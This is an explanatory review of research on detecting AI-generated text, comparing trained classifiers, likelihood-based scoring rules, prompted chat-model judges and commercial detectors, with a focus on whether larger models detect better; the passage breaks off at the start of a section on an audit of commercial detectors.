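Bigger detectors do better when they train on examples of the target generator's text. *Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) made the task hard by using 160-token passages in which a machine wrote only 20 or 40 tokens. Against a news generator with 203 million parameters, a detector that only counted words was 58.6% accurate. Recurrent networks with 49 million and 129 million parameters reached 77.6% and 80.1%, and a transformer with 203 million reached 88.4%. After training on three collections of text, a 355-million-parameter transformer that reads in both directions reached 94.1% on news, compared with 88.5% for the 203-million-parameter one. The detectors also differ in design, so size alone does not explain these gains.

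The larger transformer's advantage nearly disappeared when the generator was new to the detectors. On text from the 380-million-parameter GPT-2, the larger transformer scored 73.3% and the smaller one 73.8%. On text from the smallest GPT-2, which has 137 million parameters by Bakhtin and colleagues' count, the larger one still did better, scoring 86.0% against 82.2%.

Their experiment with whole passages most directly tests whether a larger model can catch a smaller one. The larger transformer had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. It was 99.8% accurate after further training on that model's unrestricted text, but only 66.0% accurate without it. A simple classifier that used word frequencies and was trained on the smaller model's text scored 88.3%, so training on the generator's text helped far more than having hundreds of millions of parameters. On top-k text, which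 is easier to detect, the transformer without the further training scored 93.3%, still below the simple classifier's 96.8%.

A generator's size is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is to detect, because a smaller model with a better design can be harder to catch. Bakhtin and colleagues compared a 176-million-parameter convolutional generator with a 45-million-parameter transformer that predicted text slightly better. The same 203-million-parameter detector, trained on each in turn, was 92.9% accurate against the larger generator and 87.9% against the smaller.

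Within one type of generator, though, larger models are harder to catch. Pagnoni and colleagues trained and tested detectors on text from each of six models, and accuracy fell from 99.5% for the smallest GPT-2 to 92.8% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Errors therefore became 14 times as common, rising from 0.5% to 7.2%, although the drop in accuracy seems mild given that GPT-3 is 1,400 times as large as the smallest GPT-2 and the detectors had at most a few hundred million parameters.

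These tests also used fairly long passages. The large RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 fell from 96.4% on 256-token passages to 85.7% at 64 tokens, about the length of a social media post, and to 76.4% at 32.

### New subjects and new generators

A familiar small generator can become hard to detect after further training on a new subject. Pagnoni and colleagues further trained GPT-2 models on news about COVID-19, without trying to make them evasive. They then tested detectors trained on general web text generated by the largest GPT-2. Against the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, the large RoBERTa detector was only 75.9% accurate, while one trained on the COVID-19 text reached 99.7%. A large ELECTRA detector without that training reached 95.2%. The RoBERTa and ELECTRA detectors are similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference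 between them. Pagnoni and colleagues suspect that ELECTRA was better prepared by its original training, in which it looked for replaced words.

Detectors may also learn an irrelevant feature that happens to separate human from machine text. In one collection of human-written news, punctuation had extra spaces before it. A detector trained on this collection was 99.9% accurate on similar data but only 60% accurate when the human and machine text had the same spacing. A larger network could have learned the same shortcut.

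A generator wholly new to the detector can be harder still to catch. When Pagnoni and colleagues withheld GPT-3's text from training, the large RoBERTa detector was 64.8% accurate on it. Pu and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of 11 generators, leaving out GPT-3 and GPT-4. It was 42.7% accurate on GPT-4's news text, which is worse than guessing. When they kept GPT-3 in the mixture and instead removed GPT-4 and the larger of two LLaMA models, accuracy on GPT-4's text was 84.6%.

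How the generators were trained may have mattered more than GPT-4's size. Removing both LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from the mixture lowered accuracy on them by only about 3 to 4 points, but the remaining mixture still contained several models that, like LLaMA, had only learned to continue text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were the only two instruction-tuned models in the set. Pu and colleagues expected a larger detector to give similar results but did not test one.

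Trained classifiers still fail on some newer generators. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers, trained on different datasets, on text from models that neither had seen in training. One missed few texts from DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed many texts from Gemini. Each classifier did well on the generator that the other did poorly on, so neither generator's text was simply too human to detect.

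### Larger detectors and formal human writing

Early studies mostly reported accuracy on human text from the same sources as the training data. More recent work has examined how detectors classify text by other human writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that trained classifiers rely heavily on how predictable a text is, and that language models already represent this before they are trained for detection. Across nine models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, a single direction in each model's internal representation before detection training separated the model's own text from human text with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99.

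Polished, formal prose is predictable too. Smirnov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a detector and found that it wrongly flagged between 43% and 61% of *New York Times* text, depending on passage length. An ELECTRA detector with 110 million parameters wrongly flagged 33.5%. The larger detector had wrongly flagged none of the human text from the question-and-answer collection used in its training, so a test on that collection alone would not have revealed the problem.

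The two detectors had different training procedures, so these figures don't prove that size made the problem worse, and Smirnov warns against comparing their magnitudes. The share of newspaper text flagged also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold until the 8-billion-parameter detector caught 90% of machine-written text cut that share from 61% to 16%. Raising it further, to a detection rate of 80%, cut the share to 5%, still several times the strict limit of 1%.

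Two other comparisons suggest that detector size makes little difference. The correlation between a detector's score and how improbable the text was under another language model was about −0.25 for detectors with 110 million and 8 billion parameters alike. When Smirnov set OpenAI's two released RoBERTa detectors to flag 5% of informal human text, the larger one flagged 12% of formal student essays and the smaller one 10%.

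The same work is a more recent example of how knowing the generator helps. A simple classifier on top of an unmodified 110-million-parameter network reached an AUC of 0.893 on generators that were new to the main detector, with only about 25 labelled examples per class, compared with 0.831 for full training on about 30,000 other texts.

### Have larger detectors changed the picture?

Trained detectors have grown since 2019. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) trained four open models, with 3, 8, 12 and 24 billion parameters, to estimate how much of a text's wording came from AI. The largest was the most accurate. This is consistent with a benefit from size, but the two smaller models came from the Llama family and the two larger ones from Mistral, so the difference in family could also explain the result.

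When Thai and colleagues used the best detector to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, its average F1 score was 0.904. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of relevant items it finds. The score fell to 0.850 on text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.866 on emails, neither of which was in the training data. These drops are much smaller than those in the early studies, although the test is different. The training set had 60,000 examples, with machine text from three companies' models and more than 200 editing instructions, and this variety may have helped as much as the detector's size.

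*LLMTrace* (2025) compares two detectors that find machine-written stretches in mixed texts, one built on a Mistral language model and the other on mmBERT, a much smaller network. On 4,539 texts from leading closed models, the smaller detector did slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.855 against 0.828. The Mistral detector did better on open generators with more than 8 billion parameters, but that comparison used only 145 texts.

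Both detectors scored lowest on text from the smallest generators (up to 8 billion parameters), at 0.475 and 0.453. Only 32 texts came from these models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Scores were probably low because the models that wrote most of these texts were rare in the detectors' training data.

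## Why do small models sometimes score machine text better than large ones?

A likelihood scorer works only if its language model gives machine text and human text different scores. A larger model usually assigns higher probabilities to both, which can shrink the difference or reverse it. In the best-known experiment on scorer size, from 2023, small models did best. Later experiments with other scoring rules have had mixed results, and the rule has often mattered more than the scorer's size.

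### How a likelihood scorer works

The simplest rule uses the text's log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the log-probability is −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6, or about −1.5 per token. The rule treats text as more machine-like the closer this average is to zero.

A text's subject also affects the log-probability a model gives it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the reply a lower log-probability than it gives the average human text. The prompt had led to improbable words, and Falcon-7B scored the reply without the prompt. Better detection rules therefore compare each text's score with a baseline computed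 for that text.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, get the baseline from altered copies of the text:

1. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are missing, then fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times.
2. The scorer computes the log-probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's log-probability.

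For a text *x* with *k* altered copies *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and a scorer that assigns probability *p*, the result is

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

If the original has a log-probability of −280 and the copies average −300, *d* is 20. Mitchell and colleagues call *d* a measure of curvature, because a generator's text tends to lie near a local peak of its own probability function, where almost any small change makes the text less probable. Changes to human text can move the probability either way. In practice, they divide *d* by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. When GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored news articles it had generated itself, this rule reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier rule.

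### Cheaper baselines

Scoring 100 copies is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the copies with a calculation that was 340 times faster in their test. At each position, the scorer already has a probability for every token that could have come next. From these, the detector works out the log-probability it would expect if the tokens were random draws from the model's predictions (*μ*), and the standard deviation (*σ*). The score is

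*d*(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose that at each of 100 positions there are three possible tokens, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The text's expected log-probability is −80.2, with a standard deviation of 7.0. A text that uses the three tokens 70, 20 and 10 times matches the expected value and scores 0. One that uses them 85, 10 and 5 times has a log-probability of −57.9, which is 3.2 standard deviations higher, so it scores 3.2. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, human texts typically scored close to 0 and machine texts around 3.

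Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity (the average log-probability with the sign reversed) by a cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly one model's predictions match the other's. It classifies text with a ratio below 0.901 as machine-made. It correctly flagged the capybara text, which scored 0.73. It also flagged the US Constitution, which scored 0.668 / 0.879 = 0.76, so Binoculars can also produce false positives on famous documents.

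### The experiment that favoured small scorers

When the generator can't be used to score its own text, the choice of substitute matters. Mitchell and colleagues used three models to score each other's text and found that GPT-2 and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo were better substitutes than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger version of this test. It applied the DetectGPT rule with 23 scorers, from 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to text from 15 generators. Each test pool had 300 human texts, either Wikipedia passages or Reddit stories, and 300 machine texts that continued the first 20 tokens of the human ones.

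The best fully trained scorer was OPT-125M, a Facebook model with 125 million parameters. Its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.46 for OPT-6.7B, which is more than 50 times as large. On text from ChatGPT, OPT-125M reached 0.81, OPT-6.7B reached 0.58 and GPT-J reached 0.45. The large scorers did worst on text from small generators, where a defender would expect size to help.

Similarity to the generator helped only a little. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUC of 0.91, and smaller OPT models detected it with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89. The smallest GPT-Neo, from a different family but trained on much of the same data, reached 0.86. A GPT-2 of the same size, trained on different data, reached 0.84.

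### Why the large scorers failed

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared how three sizes of OPT scored human and machine text. The largest model fitted human text better, so it gave that text a higher log-probability and curvature. It scored text from smaller generators lower on both measures than its own output. The smallest model gave human text low scores and text from nearly every generator higher scores, because the generators were its own size or larger.

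These invented figures for a passage of about 100 tokens show how the ranking can flip:

| Scorer | Text | Log-probability | Average of copies | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Human | −330 | −335 | 5 |
| Small | Small generator | −280 | −300 | 20 |
| Large | Human | −260 | −275 | 15 |
| Large | Small generator | −270 | −280 | 10 |

The large scorer assigns both texts a higher probability, which makes it the better language model here, but it is the worse detector because it gives the human text the higher *d*.

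Partly trained models are a good test of this explanation, because their fit to human text changes during training while their size does not. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Pythia models saved at six points in training, from 1,000 steps to the full 143,000. For each size they examined closely, the final version was the worst scorer and one from the middle of training was the best. Full training hurt detection more in larger models. How closely a scorer fits human text therefore seems to matter more than its size.

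The choice of human text may have exaggerated the effect. High curvature is also a sign that a passage was in the scorer's training data, and larger models memorize more of that data. Most of the scorers had trained on the Pile, which includes Wikipedia, and some of the human test passages came from Wikipedia. Consistent with this concern, Mitchell and colleagues found that when each model scored its own output, the AUC on Wikipedia passages fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX, which had also trained on the Pile. On news it fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. A defender checking new essays or emails would have less of this problem.

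### Larger scorers under other rules

The DetectGPT rule is unusually sensitive to the choice of scorer. In Bao and colleagues' tests on five open generators, its average AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.874 when GPT-Neo-2.7B scored the text instead of the model that wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT fell only from 0.989 to 0.968 when it used GPT-J for the baseline and GPT-Neo as scorer. A scorer larger than the generator can do well, since this setup reached 0.983 on text from GPT-2, which is smaller than either model, compared with 0.852 for DetectGPT.

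*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest case for large scorers. Companies that sell access to closed models may reveal only the probabilities of the actual token and a few top alternatives. Glimpse estimates the rest, for example by assuming that probability falls by a constant factor from each alternative to the next. These estimates are enough for Fast-DetectGPT, which needs the list of probabilities but not the tokens they belong to. The table shows AUCs, along with the parameter counts given by Bao and colleagues.

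| Scorer | Parameters | On GPT-4 text | On Gemini 1.5 Pro text | Average, five generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | 0.965 | 0.895 | 0.955 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.937 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.919 |
| GPT-Neo (with GPT-J) | 2.7 billion (6 billion) | 0.900 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.727 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
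| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.746 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.574 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

Among OpenAI's models, the larger ones did better, but the gains are modest. Bao and colleagues present this result as a reply to Mireshghallah and colleagues. Davinci has about 135 times as many parameters as Babbage, and its average AUC is 0.018 higher. GPT-3.5, which has as many parameters as Davinci but further training as an assistant, improved on Davinci by almost as much. Some of the gain came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scoring their own output in part of the test. When the false-positive rate had to be below 0.1%, Babbage, the smallest of the four, did best.

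Size predicts little among the open models. Phi-2, which has as many parameters as GPT-Neo, and Llama 3, which has more, both did far worse than GPT-Neo. Even so, Fast-DetectGPT's software page now recommends a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, according to *SPADE* (2026). A pair may well do better than the single Llama 3 model in the table.

Other comparisons are just as uneven. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that replacing the smallest GPT-2 with the largest lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.892 on one set of questions and answers, and raised it from 0.907 to 0.931 on another. In Hans and colleagues' tests, Binoculars had an AUC of at least 0.996 with Llama pairs of either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. But one 13-billion-parameter pair with an AUC of 0.997 detected only 0.3% of the machine texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

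A scorer that works well with one rule can also work poorly with another. *RepreGuard* (2025) uses a model's internal activity instead of its probabilities, and with this method Phi-2 reached an AUC of 0.941, close to the 0.947 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. When *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) replaced a base Llama model with its instruction-tuned version, the score for plain log-probability rose from 66.4 to 77.5, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 63.8 to 59.8.

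Adapting a scorer to the generator can improve detection without making the scorer larger. *kNNProxy* (2026) adapted one of the two Falcon models in Binoculars, and the average AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.990.

### Large scorers and small generators

Glimpse used only leading commercial models as generators, so it doesn't test the case in which Mireshghallah and colleagues saw the worst failures. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) comes closer, running Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit text with different scorers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the scorer, the AUC was 0.67 on text from GPT-2 and 0.68 on text from GPT-Neo-2.7B, but 0.88 on text from the larger Llama 2 13B. The pattern Mireshghallah and colleagues found therefore reappeared with a newer scorer and a different detection rule.

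However, GPT-J reached 0.93 on both small generators, although it is also larger than they are, so being larger than the generator is evidently not enough to make a scorer fail. GPT-J also had the best average of the three scorers tested, ahead of Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. It is older and closer in style to the small generators, which may have helped, but it also reached 0.94 on text from GPT-4 Turbo.

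### Newer generators and a newer rule

Many of these comparisons use generators from 2023 or earlier, and text from newer generators can evade the same detection rules. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of news texts from Llama 2 13B but only 2% of those from GPT-5-Chat.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that holds up better on recent models. The scorer computes each token's probability twice, once from all the preceding text and once from the previous token alone. If the probability is 0.6 with the full text and 0.1 with only the previous token, the gain in log-probability is log 6, or about 1.8. The detector subtracts the gain expected at that position under the scorer's probabilities, adds up the differences, and divides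 by their expected standard deviation. Machine text tends to score higher than human text.

The test used 2,000 human texts and 2,000 machine texts from eight open generators with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC for three rules, each using a single scorer.

| Rule | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.374 | 0.430 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
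| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.263 | 0.428 | 0.424 | 0.465 |
| Context perturbation (the new rule) | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.870 |

With the same Llama 3.1 scorer, changing the rule from Fast-DetectGPT to context perturbation raised the AUC from 0.465 to 0.870. No change of scorer in the table made nearly as much difference. The older rules did best with the largest scorer, though still close to guessing, while the new rule did worst with the largest and second best with the smallest. The four models also differ in age and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of size, but it gives a defender no reason to expect a larger scorer to do better.

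The results for individual generators show why the older rules fail. With Falcon-7B as scorer, plain log-probability had an AUC of 0.78 on text from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but only 0.03 on text from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The low AUC means that the smaller model's text almost always looked less machine-like than human text. Reversing the rule would catch nearly all of that text but fail on the larger model's, so the defender would need to know which generator wrote the text. The smaller model's text also had the lower AUC in the other three families. The GPT-OSS result can't be explained by large scorers undervaluing text from smaller generators, because Falcon-7B is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B.

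Context perturbation removed most of these differences, reaching 0.977 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.950 on the 72-billion-parameter version. GPT-OSS-20B remained the hardest to detect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which is already higher than most defenders could accept, the method caught 86% of the texts from GPT-OSS-120B but only 37% of those from GPT-OSS-20B.

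## Do more capable chat models recognise AI text better?

They do. When Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same detection task, the models with the highest general ability were also the best at detection, and the top scorers did about as well as a top commercial detector. It is less clear that size is the reason, because one model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better than a model from the same family with 2.4 trillion.

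### Why chat models seemed hopeless at this

A chat model has no memory of the texts it has written for other people, so if someone pastes in an essay and asks whether ChatGPT wrote it, the answer is a guess based on style. People have often mistaken this guess for a record of what the model wrote. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs recalls a professor at Texas A&M who gave several students zeroes because ChatGPT had said it wrote their papers.

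n8programs also measured how good such guesses were, using 100 passages, half of them by people, and asking each model for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 49% of the time and GPT-4 52%, no better than tossing a coin. Academic studies came to a similar view, including one from 2023 by Bhattacharjee and Liu. As Desai and colleagues summarize this work, prompted models were biased towards one label and did worse than trained classifiers.

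A chat model's bias towards one answer can hide its ability to recognise AI text. *Detecting the Machine*, a benchmark from March 2026, scored open models by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. For example, if the question is whether AI wrote the text, and "yes" has a probability of 12% and "no" 28%, the score is 12/40, or 0.3. Llama 2 13B leaned towards "no" whatever the text. The researchers reversed the question, asking whether a person wrote the text, and subtracted the model's average leaning over 50 prompts. The range of its AUCs across the tests rose from 0.36–0.71 to 0.64–0.90, with no change in the model's size. The new question probably accounts for most of the improvement, because subtracting a constant can't change the order of the scores, and the AUC depends only on that order.

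### Judges with 1 to 14 billion parameters

The benchmark's texts were answers to questions, written by people, ChatGPT or Mistral 7B. The table gives AUCs for judges that answered at once and for judges that first reasoned in writing.

| Judge | ChatGPT text | Mistral 7B text | ChatGPT text, with reasoning | Mistral 7B text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.57 | 0.51 | Not tested | Not tested |
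| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.52 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters performed close to chance, and those with 7 billion or more did better. Among the larger models, size did not reliably predict performance. Qwen2.5 14B did worse than Llama 2 13B, and on ChatGPT text it did no better than the Qwen model half its size.

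The Mistral texts directly test a larger detector against a smaller generator. Qwen2.5 14B is twice the size of Mistral 7B, yet it mislabelled 62 of 200 texts, including 41 human answers that it flagged as AI. A trained RoBERTa classifier with only 125 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.97 on the same kind of text, although its training examples came from ChatGPT. But its default threshold suited the new texts badly, and it flagged about 40% of the human answers.

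Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. Llama 2 13B improved on both kinds of text, but the test used only 30 texts of each kind, so the margin of error was roughly ±0.13. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini got worse. GPT-4o mini's ordinary prompt already required it to rate seven features of the text, such as hedging and personal voice, so further reasoning may have added little.

Labelled examples in the prompt lowered the AUC of every judge with at least 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 14B's AUC fell to 0.32 on ChatGPT text. Reversing its answers would have given 0.68, so it could partly distinguish the two kinds of text but tended to swap the labels. That looks more like a problem with the prompt than a lack of ability.

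### From near guessing to 94%

Desai and colleagues tested much stronger models on a wider range of writing. They used 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic papers. All 72 judges labelled a sample of 860 documents, and ten labelled the full collection.

The judges had to say both who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, since a person may write up a chatbot's plot or have a chatbot polish an argument. This gives four combinations, and the main accuracy figure is their average. A judge that always answered "human" would therefore score 50% on prose. The rarest combination, stories that people wrote from a model's ideas, counts for a quarter of the score even though the sample has only 50 of them.

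On prose, GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 55%, barely better than always answering "human". GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scored 94%. Of the 72 models, 61 had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the study's measure of general ability. The correlation between this index and detection accuracy was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so differences in the index account for about 88% of the variation in accuracy (0.94 squared). Accuracy here means getting both the prose and the ideas right, so the correlation doesn't measure recognition of machine-written prose alone.

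Better prompting doesn't explain the improvement on prose. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 88.3% of a development set correctly with a bare question and 89.8% with the full instructions. The instructions mattered far more for ideas, where they cut the false-positive rate from 22.9% to 2.2%.

In their explanations, the judges mentioned features that earlier research had linked to AI writing, such as hedged claims. For one story whose ideas came from a model, Fable 5.2 attributed the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

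### How the best judges compare with Pangram

The table compares Pangram 4.1, a trained classifier, with four prompted judges on the full collection.

| Detector | AI texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI rewrites of human text missed | Cost per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.1% | 0.10% | 16.7% | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 0.10% | 17.6% | $55 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.7% | 0.01% | 18.7% | $93 |
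| Pangram 4.1 | 3.3% | 0.00% | Not scored | $376 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.6% | 2.15% | 37.5% | About $2 |

The three leading judges missed fewer AI texts and cost less than Pangram. Pangram had no false positives in 9,687 English documents and Gemini 4 Carbon had one, too small a difference to rank the two. Sol and Opus 5.5 each had about ten. Desai and colleagues report that Vals AI had already found Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors in a September 2026 evaluation based on private writing samples.

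The rewrites are a harder case. They include any human text that a language model has edited, even lightly. In the lightest version from one dataset, the model changed a median of only 2% of the words, so some of the "misses" are reasonable judgements about text that is still mostly human. The researchers did not score Pangram here because it uses a stricter definition of AI editing.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, and counting rewrites as AI text, the leading judges reliably detect the AI text in these benchmarks. Opus 5.5 catches 96% of it, and Sol and Carbon catch about 95%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheapest judge in the table, is not reliable by this standard, because meeting the 1% limit requires a higher threshold, which lowers its detection rate from 83% to 62%.

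#### How far the results carry over

The false-positive rates leave out 2,002 supposedly human documents, mainly because the researchers suspected machine translation in non-English text. A few were web pages with AI summaries attached. With those documents included, Sol flagged 1.0% of human texts, Carbon 0.3% and Pangram 0.1%. Sol must therefore have flagged about 5% of the excluded documents, and Pangram less than 1%. Some of these flags were probably correct, but the near-zero rates apply only to English text that is very likely to be human.

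The judges may also have seen the benchmarks in training, but two of them did nearly as well when Desai and colleagues gave them 200 newer stories. Opus 5.5 labelled the prose correctly in 98.7% of cases and Sol in 96.5%, compared with 99.2% and 98.1% for fiction in the main collection. The researchers also tested whether judges relied on dates, since a text from before 2022 is almost certainly human. Changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 altered no more of the leading judges' verdicts than running the same prompt twice did.

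Recent news was harder to assess because nobody knew for certain who had written it. The researchers collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from two days in November 2026, after every judge in the test had been released, and used Pangram's labels as the reference. Of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human, Carbon flagged 0.5%, other leading judges up to 5%, and DeepSeek 21%. Of the 188 that Pangram labelled AI, Fable 5.2 flagged 95%, but Carbon flagged only 78% and Opus 5.5 only 77%. Pangram may be wrong in some of the cases where a judge disagreed with it. Still, the leading judges disagreed with one another far more than they did on the benchmarks, perhaps because newer generators had written some of the articles.

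Bradley Emi, one of the paper's co-authors, works for Pangram, which also provided credits for the research. Another co-author works for Google DeepMind. The main finding hardly favours Pangram, since cheaper general-purpose models performed about as well as its product. Pangram's low false-positive rate also fits Epoch AI's finding that commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI.

### Size, ability or familiarity?

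The study includes open models with published sizes, which allows a direct check on whether larger judges do better. The table below uses a simpler measure, the share of all 860 documents whose prose the judge labelled correctly. About two-thirds of the documents had AI prose, so always answering "AI" would score 68% and always answering "human" would score 32%.

| Judge | Released | Parameters | Prose labelled correctly |
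|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 70 billion | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 32 billion | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 397 billion, 17 billion per token | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | February 2026 | 27 billion | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion per token | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 78.0% |

In both generations of Qwen, the 27-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the much larger one. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the extra parameters helped. Qwen3.5 397B might have done worse because it uses fewer parameters per token than the smaller model, but the 2.4-trillion-parameter model in the other pair uses more than three times as many as its smaller counterpart. Two years of progress raised the score from 30.5% to 78.0%, even though the newer model is less than half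 as large as the older one.

The closed models give more support to the idea that larger models recognise AI text better. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July 2026. The cheapest, at about $2 per 1,000 documents, labelled 80.7% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% for the middle version ($14) and 86.4% for the most expensive ($38). Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all released within about two weeks, scored 76.9%, 85.9% and 90.9%. The more expensive versions are probably larger, and newer training data is unlikely to explain their higher scores because each company released its versions at nearly the same time. However, the versions may differ in ways other than size, and OpenAI's most expensive version scored less than 6 percentage points higher than its cheapest, at about twenty times the cost.

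#### Have newer judges simply read more AI text?

Recent models were trained on far more AI-written text than GPT-4 was. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the tokens in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A judge may therefore have learned what AI writing looks like without being trained to detect it.

n8programs tested this idea by giving older models the examples they lacked. With four human and four AI passages in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on the 100-passage test rose from 52% to 85%. GPT-4 was evidently able to tell the two apart once it had seen what to look for. GPT-5.5 reached 99% with examples, so a difference in ability probably remained.

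A harder test used 1,526 passages that had fooled another model twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 was 86.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 72.9% accurate. With eight examples of each kind, they reached 96.2% and 93.8%, so the gap shrank from 14 points to about 2. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by a few points, but it clearly helped Sonnet 4.6 only when there were no examples. Here, too, examples helped more than extra computing on each passage.

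These results conflict with *Detecting the Machine*, where examples made judges worse. The models there were mostly much smaller, and the method picked examples that resembled the text being judged, which may have misled the judges. Pangram paid for n8programs's tests, and its chief executive suggested them. n8programs advises against using chat models to detect human cheating or deceit, because the best configuration on the hard set wrongly flagged 4.59% of human passages.

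#### Recognising small generators

Desai and colleagues pool text from many generators in their detection results, but they report results for individual generators in a separate experiment, where the judges had to name the lab behind each text. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other labs.

The generator's size explains little of this. Fable 5.2 traced all 75 texts from Gemma 3 27B to Google, and 89% of those from Qwen3.6 27B to its developer, Alibaba. It traced 1% of texts from the newer Qwen3.8 27B, which is the same size, to Alibaba. The judges usually mistook text from the Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, perhaps because Alibaba trained them on GPT's outputs.

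A judge that attributes Qwen's text to GPT has still correctly identified it as AI-written. The resemblance may even help a defender, since a small model that imitates a famous one also picks up its recognizable habits. A private model with an unfamiliar style would probably be harder to detect, and a base model might be too, because it hasn't been trained to write like an assistant.

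## How much do commercial text detectors miss?

In two independent audits, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of the text that well-known chatbots wrote from ordinary prompts, and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human text. They miss about 10% when a chatbot imitates a particular author. None of the tests includes the size of the detectors' models, so we can't attribute the results to size.

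### An audit with four generators

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial products (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, four models each wrote one of similar length on the same topic.

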